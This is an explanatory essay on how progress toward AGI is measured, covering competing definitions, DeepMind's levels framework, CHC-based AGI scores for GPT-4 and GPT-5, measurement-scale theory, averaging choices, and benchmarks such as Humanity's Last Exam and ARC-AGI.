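# Measuring Progress Toward AGI: Baselines, Comparable Gains and Checkpoints for Extrapolation

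## What it takes to measure progress toward AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to AI that could do the wide range of intellectual work that people do, unlike a program that only plays chess. Measuring progress toward AGI means using test results as evidence of how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is advancing. Researchers pick tasks, run an AI system on them, compare its results with those of people or earlier systems, and sometimes project the trend forward.

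In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%, on a scale where 100% means AGI. Shortening this to "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI" leaves at least five choices unstated.

Measuring progress toward AGI takes a target, tasks, a reference group, a unit and a date. The target here is an AI with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tasks from test batteries that psychologists use on people, so the tasks cover memory and reasoning but not physical skill or professional know-how. The reference group is well-educated adults, and a different group would have set a different bar. The unit is the percentage point, whose size depends on the decision to give ten broad abilities ten points each, a weighting that Hendrycks and colleagues call one of many possible ones. The date matters because GPT-5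 came out in August 2025 and newer models have since overtaken it, so GPT-5's score describes an earlier stage of AI.

A model that scores 57% on one definition of AGI can fully meet another. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could do so now, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. He later put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang and Hendrycks could agree about everything current models can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

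### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, prepared it for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He warned that such AI and nanotechnology would upset the military balance between states. He defined the term as AI that rivals the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can stand in for human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations", such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. The machine had to be able to take over the job, but it did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

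The term then disappeared from view until Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, came up with it again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI". That title seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg coauthored, gives the date as 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but conceded that no real system will ever be completely general. Goertzel also proposed distinguishing how general a system's intelligence is from how much of it there is.

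Legg later defined AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Anyone who wants to measure AGI has to decide which things and which people, because the definition leaves both open, as Kahn points out.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind turned Goertzel's distinction into a grid. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* compares nine existing definitions and replaces the single threshold with levels. The grid's two dimensions are performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks over which it performs that well.

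| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | people doing piecework online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
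| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Measuring performance and generality separately shows why Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, was no closer to AGI than a chatbot that plays chess badly. A system reaches a general level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 already wrote short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they did worse on most other tasks.

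The comparison group also changes after level 1. Level 1 refers to an unskilled person. From level 2 on, a system is compared with adults who already have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A system that moves from level 1 to level 2 has therefore passed a harder threshold against a stronger group.

The framework does not include a test. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks, and they decline to set the share of them that a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably less than 100%. Until someone specifies both, two careful people can place the same model at different levels.

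### How the target sets the baseline

A baseline is a fixed reference for judging a system's performance. It can be a task set, a group of people or an earlier model. For example, GPT-4, which scored 27% on the Hendrycks scale, is a baseline for GPT-5. Which baseline makes sense depends largely on the choice of target.

Under Legg's definition, the natural comparison is with ordinary adults doing ordinary mental tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". That requires a comparison with people who do the work for a living, since an average adult would be a useless baseline for tax law or heart surgery. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, wants to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a fair comparison has to account for what the system and the people knew beforehand.

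Some AGI targets use a company's profits as the baseline instead of human performance. Kahn cites reporting that a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues worry that economic definitions depend on deployment, so a law or a public backlash could postpone "AGI" without any change in what the system can do. Both objections seem right if the aim is to measure ability, but someone interested in economic effects might still prefer a profit target.

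These targets differ widely. Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition at about the Competent level and OpenAI's nearer to Exceptional. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, a view Morris and colleagues place at Emerging. The term "AGI" has therefore been used for performance ranging from slightly better than an unskilled person to the top 1% of skilled adults.

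Small differences in wording matter too. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares Google's phrase "most cognitive tasks" with a Microsoft description that refers to "all tasks". A system that persistently failed at one task would not be AGI under the Microsoft description but might be under Google's. Neither company specifies whether the human used for comparison is the best at the task, an average one or someone picked at random.

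Specifying the human comparison group precisely can reverse a verdict on whether AGI exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines the strong claim that AGI already exists, in a version that uses the well-educated adult as its standard. The 2025 systems fail the test built around that same adult, because passing requires parity across the whole range of abilities and theirs are very uneven.

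### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school math word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one. A task suite is a collection of longer tasks used together as one test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a small one for AGI: understand a movie, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form.

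Benchmarks stop measuring progress among leading systems once they saturate, meaning that those systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. GSM8K is saturated because the best models now solve nearly every problem, and most of the remaining difference between their scores is noise. Flat scores at the top of a saturated benchmark therefore don't show whether progress has stopped.

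Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that people care more about whether a model can do mathematics than about how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark. A model can score well without that ability if test questions leaked into its training data and it memorized the answers. Kearns also cites studies in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores sharply, which suggests that the scores did not reflect arithmetic alone.

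Exams written for people can also be misleading tests of a model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of the benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity, and only 32% compared models with a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Claims of "human-level" performance therefore often have less evidence behind them than they seem to.

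The frontier is the set of the most capable systems at a given date. GPT-4 was part of it in 2023 but no longer is. Claims about "AI progress" are usually about the frontier, so a study that tests only older or cheaper models can miss that progress.

### Three kinds of scale

We can do any arithmetic on scores, but the thing being scored may not support all of it. The standard account of this problem came out of a dispute in psychology. A British committee spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured and ended in disagreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how we can transform the numbers without losing information. Three of those kinds matter here.

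An ordinal scale records only order, so it shows which result is better but not by how much. In a race, for example, first place beat second and second beat third, but the gaps could be one second and ten minutes. Relabeling the places 1, 5 and 90 would lose nothing, because any change that preserves the order preserves all the information.

On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, so the step from 20 to 30 degrees is the same size as the step from 30 to 40. The zero is a convention, however, so ratios between values aren't meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against thinking that an object at 60°C is twice as hot as one at 30°C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. Comparisons between differences still hold after the conversion, because it multiplies every difference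 by 1.8. An interval scale can therefore also be used to measure how much better one result is than another, and whether one gain was larger than another.

A ratio scale also has a zero that means none of the quantity. Kelvin starts at absolute zero, so the two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, and the hotter one's temperature is roughly 1.1 times the other's. We can choose only the unit of a ratio scale, and changing the unit doesn't change the ratios. We need this kind of scale to say how many times better one thing is than another.

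GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Concluding that GPT-5 did better on this test requires only that higher scores mean better performance. Saying that GPT-5 is "57% of the way" to AGI also requires equal steps along the scale and agreed start and end points, because it treats the distance from 0 to 57 as comparable with the distance from 57 to 100. Calling GPT-5 "more than twice as capable" would require a true zero, but a score of 0% shows only that a system failed these particular items, and it might have passed easier ones.

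Percentages come from counting, but they do not necessarily meet the strictest standard of measurement. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* explains that right answers are not all the same size, so a count of them may be only ordinal. Stevens thought that intelligence tests were ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and researchers still dispute whether any measure of AI capability is more than that.

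The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the scheme to guide the design of statistical software, and argue that this use ignores both old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. Stevens was less strict than some of his followers, and allowed that averaging ordinal scores, though improper, often leads to fruitful results. An average of benchmark scores can also be useful, but it does not show that a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale is equivalent to one at the top.

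### Three meanings of "checkpoint"

Discussions of AI progress use the word "checkpoint" in three ways. Engineers use it to mean a version of a model saved during training. Developers can test or release any of these versions. Burnell and colleagues use the word this way when they write that evaluations used to focus on "a specific model checkpoint".

In forecasting, a checkpoint is a dated measurement of an identified system, used as a point on a trend. Two examples are "GPT-4, 2023, 27%" and "GPT-5, 2025, 57%". The years are when the models were released; Hendrycks and colleagues published both scores in October 2025. One saved version of a model can produce several checkpoints, because its score may differ between a team that tests it alone and a team that adds a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step.

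"Checkpoint" can also mean a milestone on the way to a goal, such as the Competent level in the framework of Morris and colleagues. A milestone can be defined years before any system reaches it, but a point on a trend exists only once someone has run the test, and it may not mark anything special. From here on, "checkpoint" means a dated point on a trend unless stated otherwise.

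## Choosing tasks from theories of human ability

One way to build a test for AGI is to list the mental abilities that make up general intelligence in humans, find tests for each one, and give the tests to an AI system. Working from a list helps researchers avoid testing only what AI already does well. For example, mathematics and coding benchmarks would not show that a chatbot does not retain what a user told it the day before.

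### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the dominant theory of human mental abilities, which nearly all major IQ tests now follow. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, which suggests that these tests all draw on a shared ability.

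The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words or keeping a beat. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as auditory processing. The top layer is the *g* factor, included because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at most others.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten domains on the broad abilities and gave each domain 10 points. They deliberately gave reasoning the same weight as speed, because skill at solving unfamiliar problems predicts people's performance on many other tests but may not predict AI's.

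| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
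| Long-term memory storage | recall a phone number days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | close a row of browser tabs quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Mathematics and reasoning added another 13 points. Memory storage stayed at zero because neither model had any appreciable ability to remember new information across sessions. To test this, an examiner gives the system something to remember, such as the names that go with several voices, and asks about it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

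There do not seem to be official scores for newer models. As of August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scale has two checkpoints, neither of them near today's frontier. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined the domains where GPT-5 lost points and concluded that ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough, perhaps about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's coauthors, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

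### How the points add up

A system earns most of its points by meeting set thresholds, and coming close often earns nothing. To get the 2 points for commonsense, it has to score more than 85% on a benchmark of everyday physical know-how and more than 80% on one about everyday morality. For science, it needs the top mark on American high-school Advanced Placement exams. Getting that mark in one of physics, chemistry and biology earns 1 point, and getting it in two earns 2. The third subject adds no points because the aim is to check for a decent general education.

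Other items compare the system with people. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles from IQ testing, a system earns 1 point if it reaches the human median, or 2 if it reaches the 90th percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues give the puzzles once in words and once in pictures, so the maximum is 4 points.

These thresholds can hide steady progress. The 2 points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, including a spatial test called SPACE. On part of SPACE, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for GPT-4o in 2024, 70.8% for GPT-5 in 2025 and 88.9% for the average person. GPT-5 closed more than half the gap between GPT-4o and the average person but still scored 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning.

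A model earns the 4 points for not making things up only if its hallucination rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a quiz of obscure facts. GPT-5's rate was over 30%. A successor that cut the rate to 6% would gain no points, while an improvement from 6% to 4% would add 4 points, as many as GPT-5 earned for all of its visual abilities. The total score is therefore a poor guide to how fast a particular skill is improving.

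The total also depends on how abilities are grouped into domains. If we merged vision with hearing, combined the three kinds of memory, and again gave every domain equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 67% with the same answers. If we instead merged knowledge, literacy and mathematics into one domain of school learning, its score would fall to 47%. The theory offers some guidance on where to draw the boundaries, but it doesn't imply that each broad ability makes up a tenth of general intelligence.

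Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a specification of tasks rather than a fixed dataset. They usually treat a benchmark threshold as necessary but not sufficient for passing, since a model may have memorized the benchmark. They expect people to run the tasks by hand and reach their own estimates. This should help the test outlast any one benchmark, but two graders could give the same model different scores and disagree about whether it has passed.

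### Averages and weakest links

Adding up the domain scores assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total, though most people quote the total.

A published alternative comes from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. To calculate one, raise each domain score to a power *p*, take the ordinary average of the results, and then raise that to the power 1/*p*:

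M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The lower *p* is, the less a strong domain can compensate for a weak one.

| Ten domain scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest |
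|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 30% | 93% | 89% | 81% | 30% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean barely distinguishes an all-rounder from a system that is missing an entire ability. The geometric mean does distinguish them, but raising the missing ability from 0% to 1% lifts the total from 0% to 63%. It is hard to believe that a change too small to notice in use could take a system most of the way to AGI.

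Fourati averages the results over the whole range of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of picking a single value. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%. The choice of average also changes the apparent rate of progress, since GPT-5 scores about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ordinary average and more than three times as high on Fourati's.

These lower numbers depend on how the calculation treats a zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, because a single zero would otherwise make the whole geometric mean zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with that floor, 0% with no floor, and about 39% with a floor of 1%. No test can distinguish a millionth of an ability from a hundredth, so the geometric mean is not much use for a model with a zero in its profile.

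The problem is worse within a single ability. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the items within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19%, mostly because it got zero on one card-sorting test worth a single point.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 might have scored 58% with the same abilities if the designers had made the puzzles easier. Fourati also applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used their scores on 17 existing benchmarks, so those results can't extend the series that runs from 27% to 57%.

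The disagreement is about whether AI systems can work around the abilities they lack, and sometimes they can. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by putting a whole codebase into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, and for unreliable recall by adding web search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Khoja and Hiscott similarly suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability.

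How much a missing ability matters depends on the job. A model with no long-term memory can translate a letter well, but it would struggle as an assistant who has to learn an employer's habits over several months. An arithmetic mean would overrate the model as an assistant, and a score set by its weakest ability would underrate it as a translator. The ten separate scores are more useful than any combined score because readers can check the abilities that a particular job needs.

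### DeepMind's ability profiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave out the total. Eight of the ten faculties in their framework are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

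This list differs from the CHC-based one in ways that would affect a total score. It groups vision and hearing under perception, puts general knowledge under memory, and counts attention and metacognition as separate faculties. Speed isn't one of the ten because it partly depends on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues still want evaluators to measure it.

The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms in a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample on each. Unlike the pass marks for the AGI score, percentiles would also show a model improving from the 20th percentile to the 40th.

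Burnell and colleagues set several conditions for the tasks:

- Each task should isolate a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness.
- The questions should be private, because a model that has seen the answers may be reciting them.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
- Difficulty for people should range from easy to very hard, since AI systems fail at some things that people find easy.
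- The format should vary between, for example, multiple choice and open answers, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

Access to tools can also change what a task measures. A history quiz tests memory if the system has to answer unaided, but with internet access it tests search skills. People in the comparison group should therefore have the same tools as the AI.

Existing benchmarks fall well short of these conditions. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks that do exist are fully public and may have leaked into training data. The DeepMind team is working with academics on private replacements. Its paper contains profiles only for three imaginary systems, so as of March 2026 the framework had not yet produced a measurement.

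### Whether human abilities fit AI systems

One objection to any list drawn from psychology is that AI's abilities may not divide up the way people's do. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for a group of simple tasks that includes counting the r's in "raspberry", a combination that would be very strange in a person.

A test only samples an ability. A psychologist who gives someone a few pattern puzzles can make a reasonable guess about how that person will do on other reasoning problems, because a century of data connects the two. The same guess is much riskier for a new AI model. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when the puzzles are described in words than when they are shown as pictures. A low score on the pictures may therefore reflect difficulty interpreting images more than poor reasoning.

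The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers with a rival method, argues that factor analysis won't work well for identifying the abilities of AI systems. Factor analysis detects abilities through differences between test takers. If every model in a sample can do arithmetic, arithmetic explains none of the differences between their scores, and the analysis misses it. It also misses any ability that all of the models lack. Human abilities are stable enough for this not to matter much, but new AI models arrive every few months, and the factor structure can change with them.

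Analyses of language models have so far disagreed about how many underlying abilities the models have. The ADeLe Team cites one analysis that found three, another that found one, and a third, from the research group Epoch AI, that found two. The team attributes the disagreement to the changing population of models and the narrow choice of benchmarks, many of which test mathematics and reasoning.

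Both groups that borrow from psychology anticipated the objection. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and they weight abilities equally, which avoids assuming that those most important in people are also most important in AI. Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI and that AI already has senses people lack, such as lidar, which measures distance with lasers. They call their list a starting point and say that it concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it does it.

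These replies are convincing about which abilities belong on the list. If AGI means matching a person's versatility, a system that can't remember what happened yesterday falls short, however it works internally. The replies are less convincing about how much a few test items reveal about a whole ability. On a related point, Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

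### Rating the questions

One way to check a list of abilities is to test whether it predicts which questions a model will get right. Researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft, Princeton and elsewhere tried this with ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). It covers 18 abilities, including attention, logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of various subjects, and takes its 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

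For each ability, the researchers wrote a scale, starting at 0, for how much of that ability a question demands. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study. A language model then rated every question on all 18 scales, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against people's. A chemistry problem might need level 4 knowledge of science, level 3 arithmetic and very little else.

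Next, an AI system answers the questions. Its success rate usually falls as the demand for an ability rises, and its score for that ability is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Because questions and systems are on the same scales, the researchers can predict whether a system will answer a new question correctly by comparing the system's 18 scores with the question's demands.

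The predictions are fairly good. Microsoft's *ADeLe* article reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The ADeLe Team also reports how well the method ranks questions by a model's chance of success, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The method scores 0.88 for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on held-out tasks. The small drop is encouraging because a list of abilities that didn't fit AI should predict poorly on unfamiliar tasks. But the 15 models in this experiment all date from early 2025 or before, and none of the questions involved images or sound.

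The ratings also show that many benchmarks don't test what their names suggest. For example, a logic test may depend heavily on specialist knowledge. When the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with the abilities their questions require, the best benchmark scored 40% for validity and nine scored 0%. This helps to explain why studies reach different conclusions about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another that demands more.

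In 2026, another group of researchers used ADeLe scores for 21 models to look at trends. They sorted the 18 abilities into ten groups and, for each group, fitted a line through the scores of the models that led it when they came out. All ten lines rose with no sign of a plateau, and nearly all were close to straight. By mid-2024, the leading models had overtaken a 13- or 14-year-old student in roughly the top fifth in all seven groups where the researchers could compare them. The lines have since passed level 5 in every group.

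Results beyond level 5 are shaky because no question is rated above 5. A model scores 6 when it answers easier questions so reliably that the fitted curve reaches 50% at level 6, beyond the range of the data. The method also scores each ability more or less separately, so a question that demands level 5 logic and little else counts toward the logic score in the same way as one that demands level 5 in every ability.

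The trends also leave out several leading models, including the whole Claude family. They cover only text questions answered without tools, so they can't show whether AI is getting better at seeing, hearing or remembering things from one day to the next. Those three domains account for 20 of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed on the AGI score.

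## Choosing tasks from existing benchmarks and real work

To measure AI progress, researchers usually take tasks from existing benchmarks or from work that people do for pay, rather than starting from a theory of human ability. Even the ability-based tests of Hendrycks and colleagues and the ADeLe Team borrow heavily from existing benchmarks.

### Reusing earlier benchmarks

The main reason to reuse a benchmark is continuity. If dozens of older models already have published scores, a researcher can compare a new model with them by testing only the new one. Some benchmarks also come with results for people, which are slow and expensive to collect. The first scores on a new test can't show whether AI is improving, because there are no earlier scores to compare them with.

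Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Saturation is easy to see, but leaked answers are harder to spot, and a company can train on them without intending to cheat. Keeping the questions private helps, but a company can still train its model on tasks that closely resemble them. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, gives the example of a lab that happens to buy a training environment much like someone's hidden benchmark. The model's score would go up, but the improvement might not carry over to other tasks.

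Reusing a benchmark also means reusing the errors in its answer key. A few errors hardly matter while models score 30%, but once models score 95%, the key can contain more errors than the models make.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly a benchmark can become outdated. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 very hard questions from specialists to replace saturated academic tests, on subjects from hummingbird anatomy to ancient inscriptions. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

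The improvement is very large, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Claude Fable 5.2 had tools and the models of early 2025 didn't. The answer key is also unreliable in places. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organizers reviewed similar questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If errors are anywhere near that common in other subjects, a perfect scientist would score well below 100%, and 74.2% may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

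The organizers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. The refined set is a better test of today's models, but its scores are less comparable with earlier ones. The difference between 8% on the original set and 68% on the new one is not a valid measure of improvement.

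### Dropping the questions AI can answer

The starting point was 8% partly because the organizers tried each submitted question on several leading models and generally rejected it if the models got it right. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions.

Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key. A model correctly answers 90% of the other 950, so it gets 855 marked right and scores about 86%. If the organizers drop those 855 questions and publish the remaining 145 as a new benchmark, the same model will score 0% on it.

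A low first score on a filtered test is therefore very little evidence of how far AI is from AGI. It shows that the organizers found questions that current models get wrong, and they could also find such questions for a model that knew far more than any person.

The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. These questions look hard because a model that answers them correctly gets marked wrong. In the example, all 50 faulty questions pass the filter, so their share rises from 5% of the submissions to about a third of the benchmark. Expert review should catch some of them, though the reviews of Humanity's Last Exam suggest it misses others.

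Scores on a filtered test may also rise even if AI hasn't improved. A model just as good as the one used for filtering, but with different mistakes, would answer some of the 145 questions correctly. The models used for filtering are at a disadvantage against every other model, so comparing them with a newer one exaggerates progress. Adding many new tests of this kind to an index can also distort its trend line.

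Filtering is still useful for ranking strong models. If the best models all answer the same 855 questions correctly, those questions can't be used to rank them, so it makes sense to use the testing time on the rest. But the filtered score shouldn't be used to measure how much of a subject the models have mastered.

### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI also targets the weaknesses of current AI, but its designers keep only tasks that people can do. Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic notions such as objects and counting, so specialist knowledge doesn't help.

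Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the ARC-AGI benchmark series as an attempt to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that goal.

A low score on ARC-AGI means more than a low score on Humanity's Last Exam. Ordinary people can solve ARC-AGI's puzzles, so a model that fails them lacks something people have. Most people would also do terribly on Humanity's Last Exam, which includes questions on topics such as hummingbird tendons. A high score on ARC-AGI is harder to interpret, because the designers picked one of many gaps between AI and people, and closing it doesn't close the others. The designers build a new version each time AI catches up. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks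 that are easy for people and hard for AI.

AI can now solve most of ARC-AGI-2, the second version, which GPT-5 mostly failed. The foundation runs an annual contest whose entries run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard by having several copies of an open model write and test small programs for each puzzle. It ran in 12 hours on four graphics processors.

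ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The system has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers calibrated the difficulty on human testers, and ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game.

Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks. The scoring rule at launch compared the number of actions that the system took with a human baseline and squared the result:

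level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

The score can't exceed 100%. If people need 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. A system that finishes many levels inefficiently can therefore get a low total. The penalty reflects Chollet's focus on efficient learning.

| System | Conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | standard scaffold | 62.7% |
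| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's preferred kind of scaffold | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's preferred kind of scaffold | 100% |
| Tufa Labs, contest winner | offline, limited hardware | 72.56% |
| Frieder's entry | offline, public leaderboard | 75.56% |

The two GPT-6 Astra results come from running the same model with different scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other scaffold preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. The whole test cost about $19,000 with this scaffold, compared with $26,000 with the standard one.

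OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with its own scaffold. On the official leaderboard, no frontier model had got past that game's first level.

Both set-ups are defensible, because a common scaffold is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while a scaffold that suits the model gives a better idea of what it can do. GPT-6 Astra can learn these games about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

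### Samples of paid work

To test whether an AI system could prepare a legal brief or edit a video, researchers collect examples of paid work and ask someone to judge the AI's version, since puzzles can't show this.

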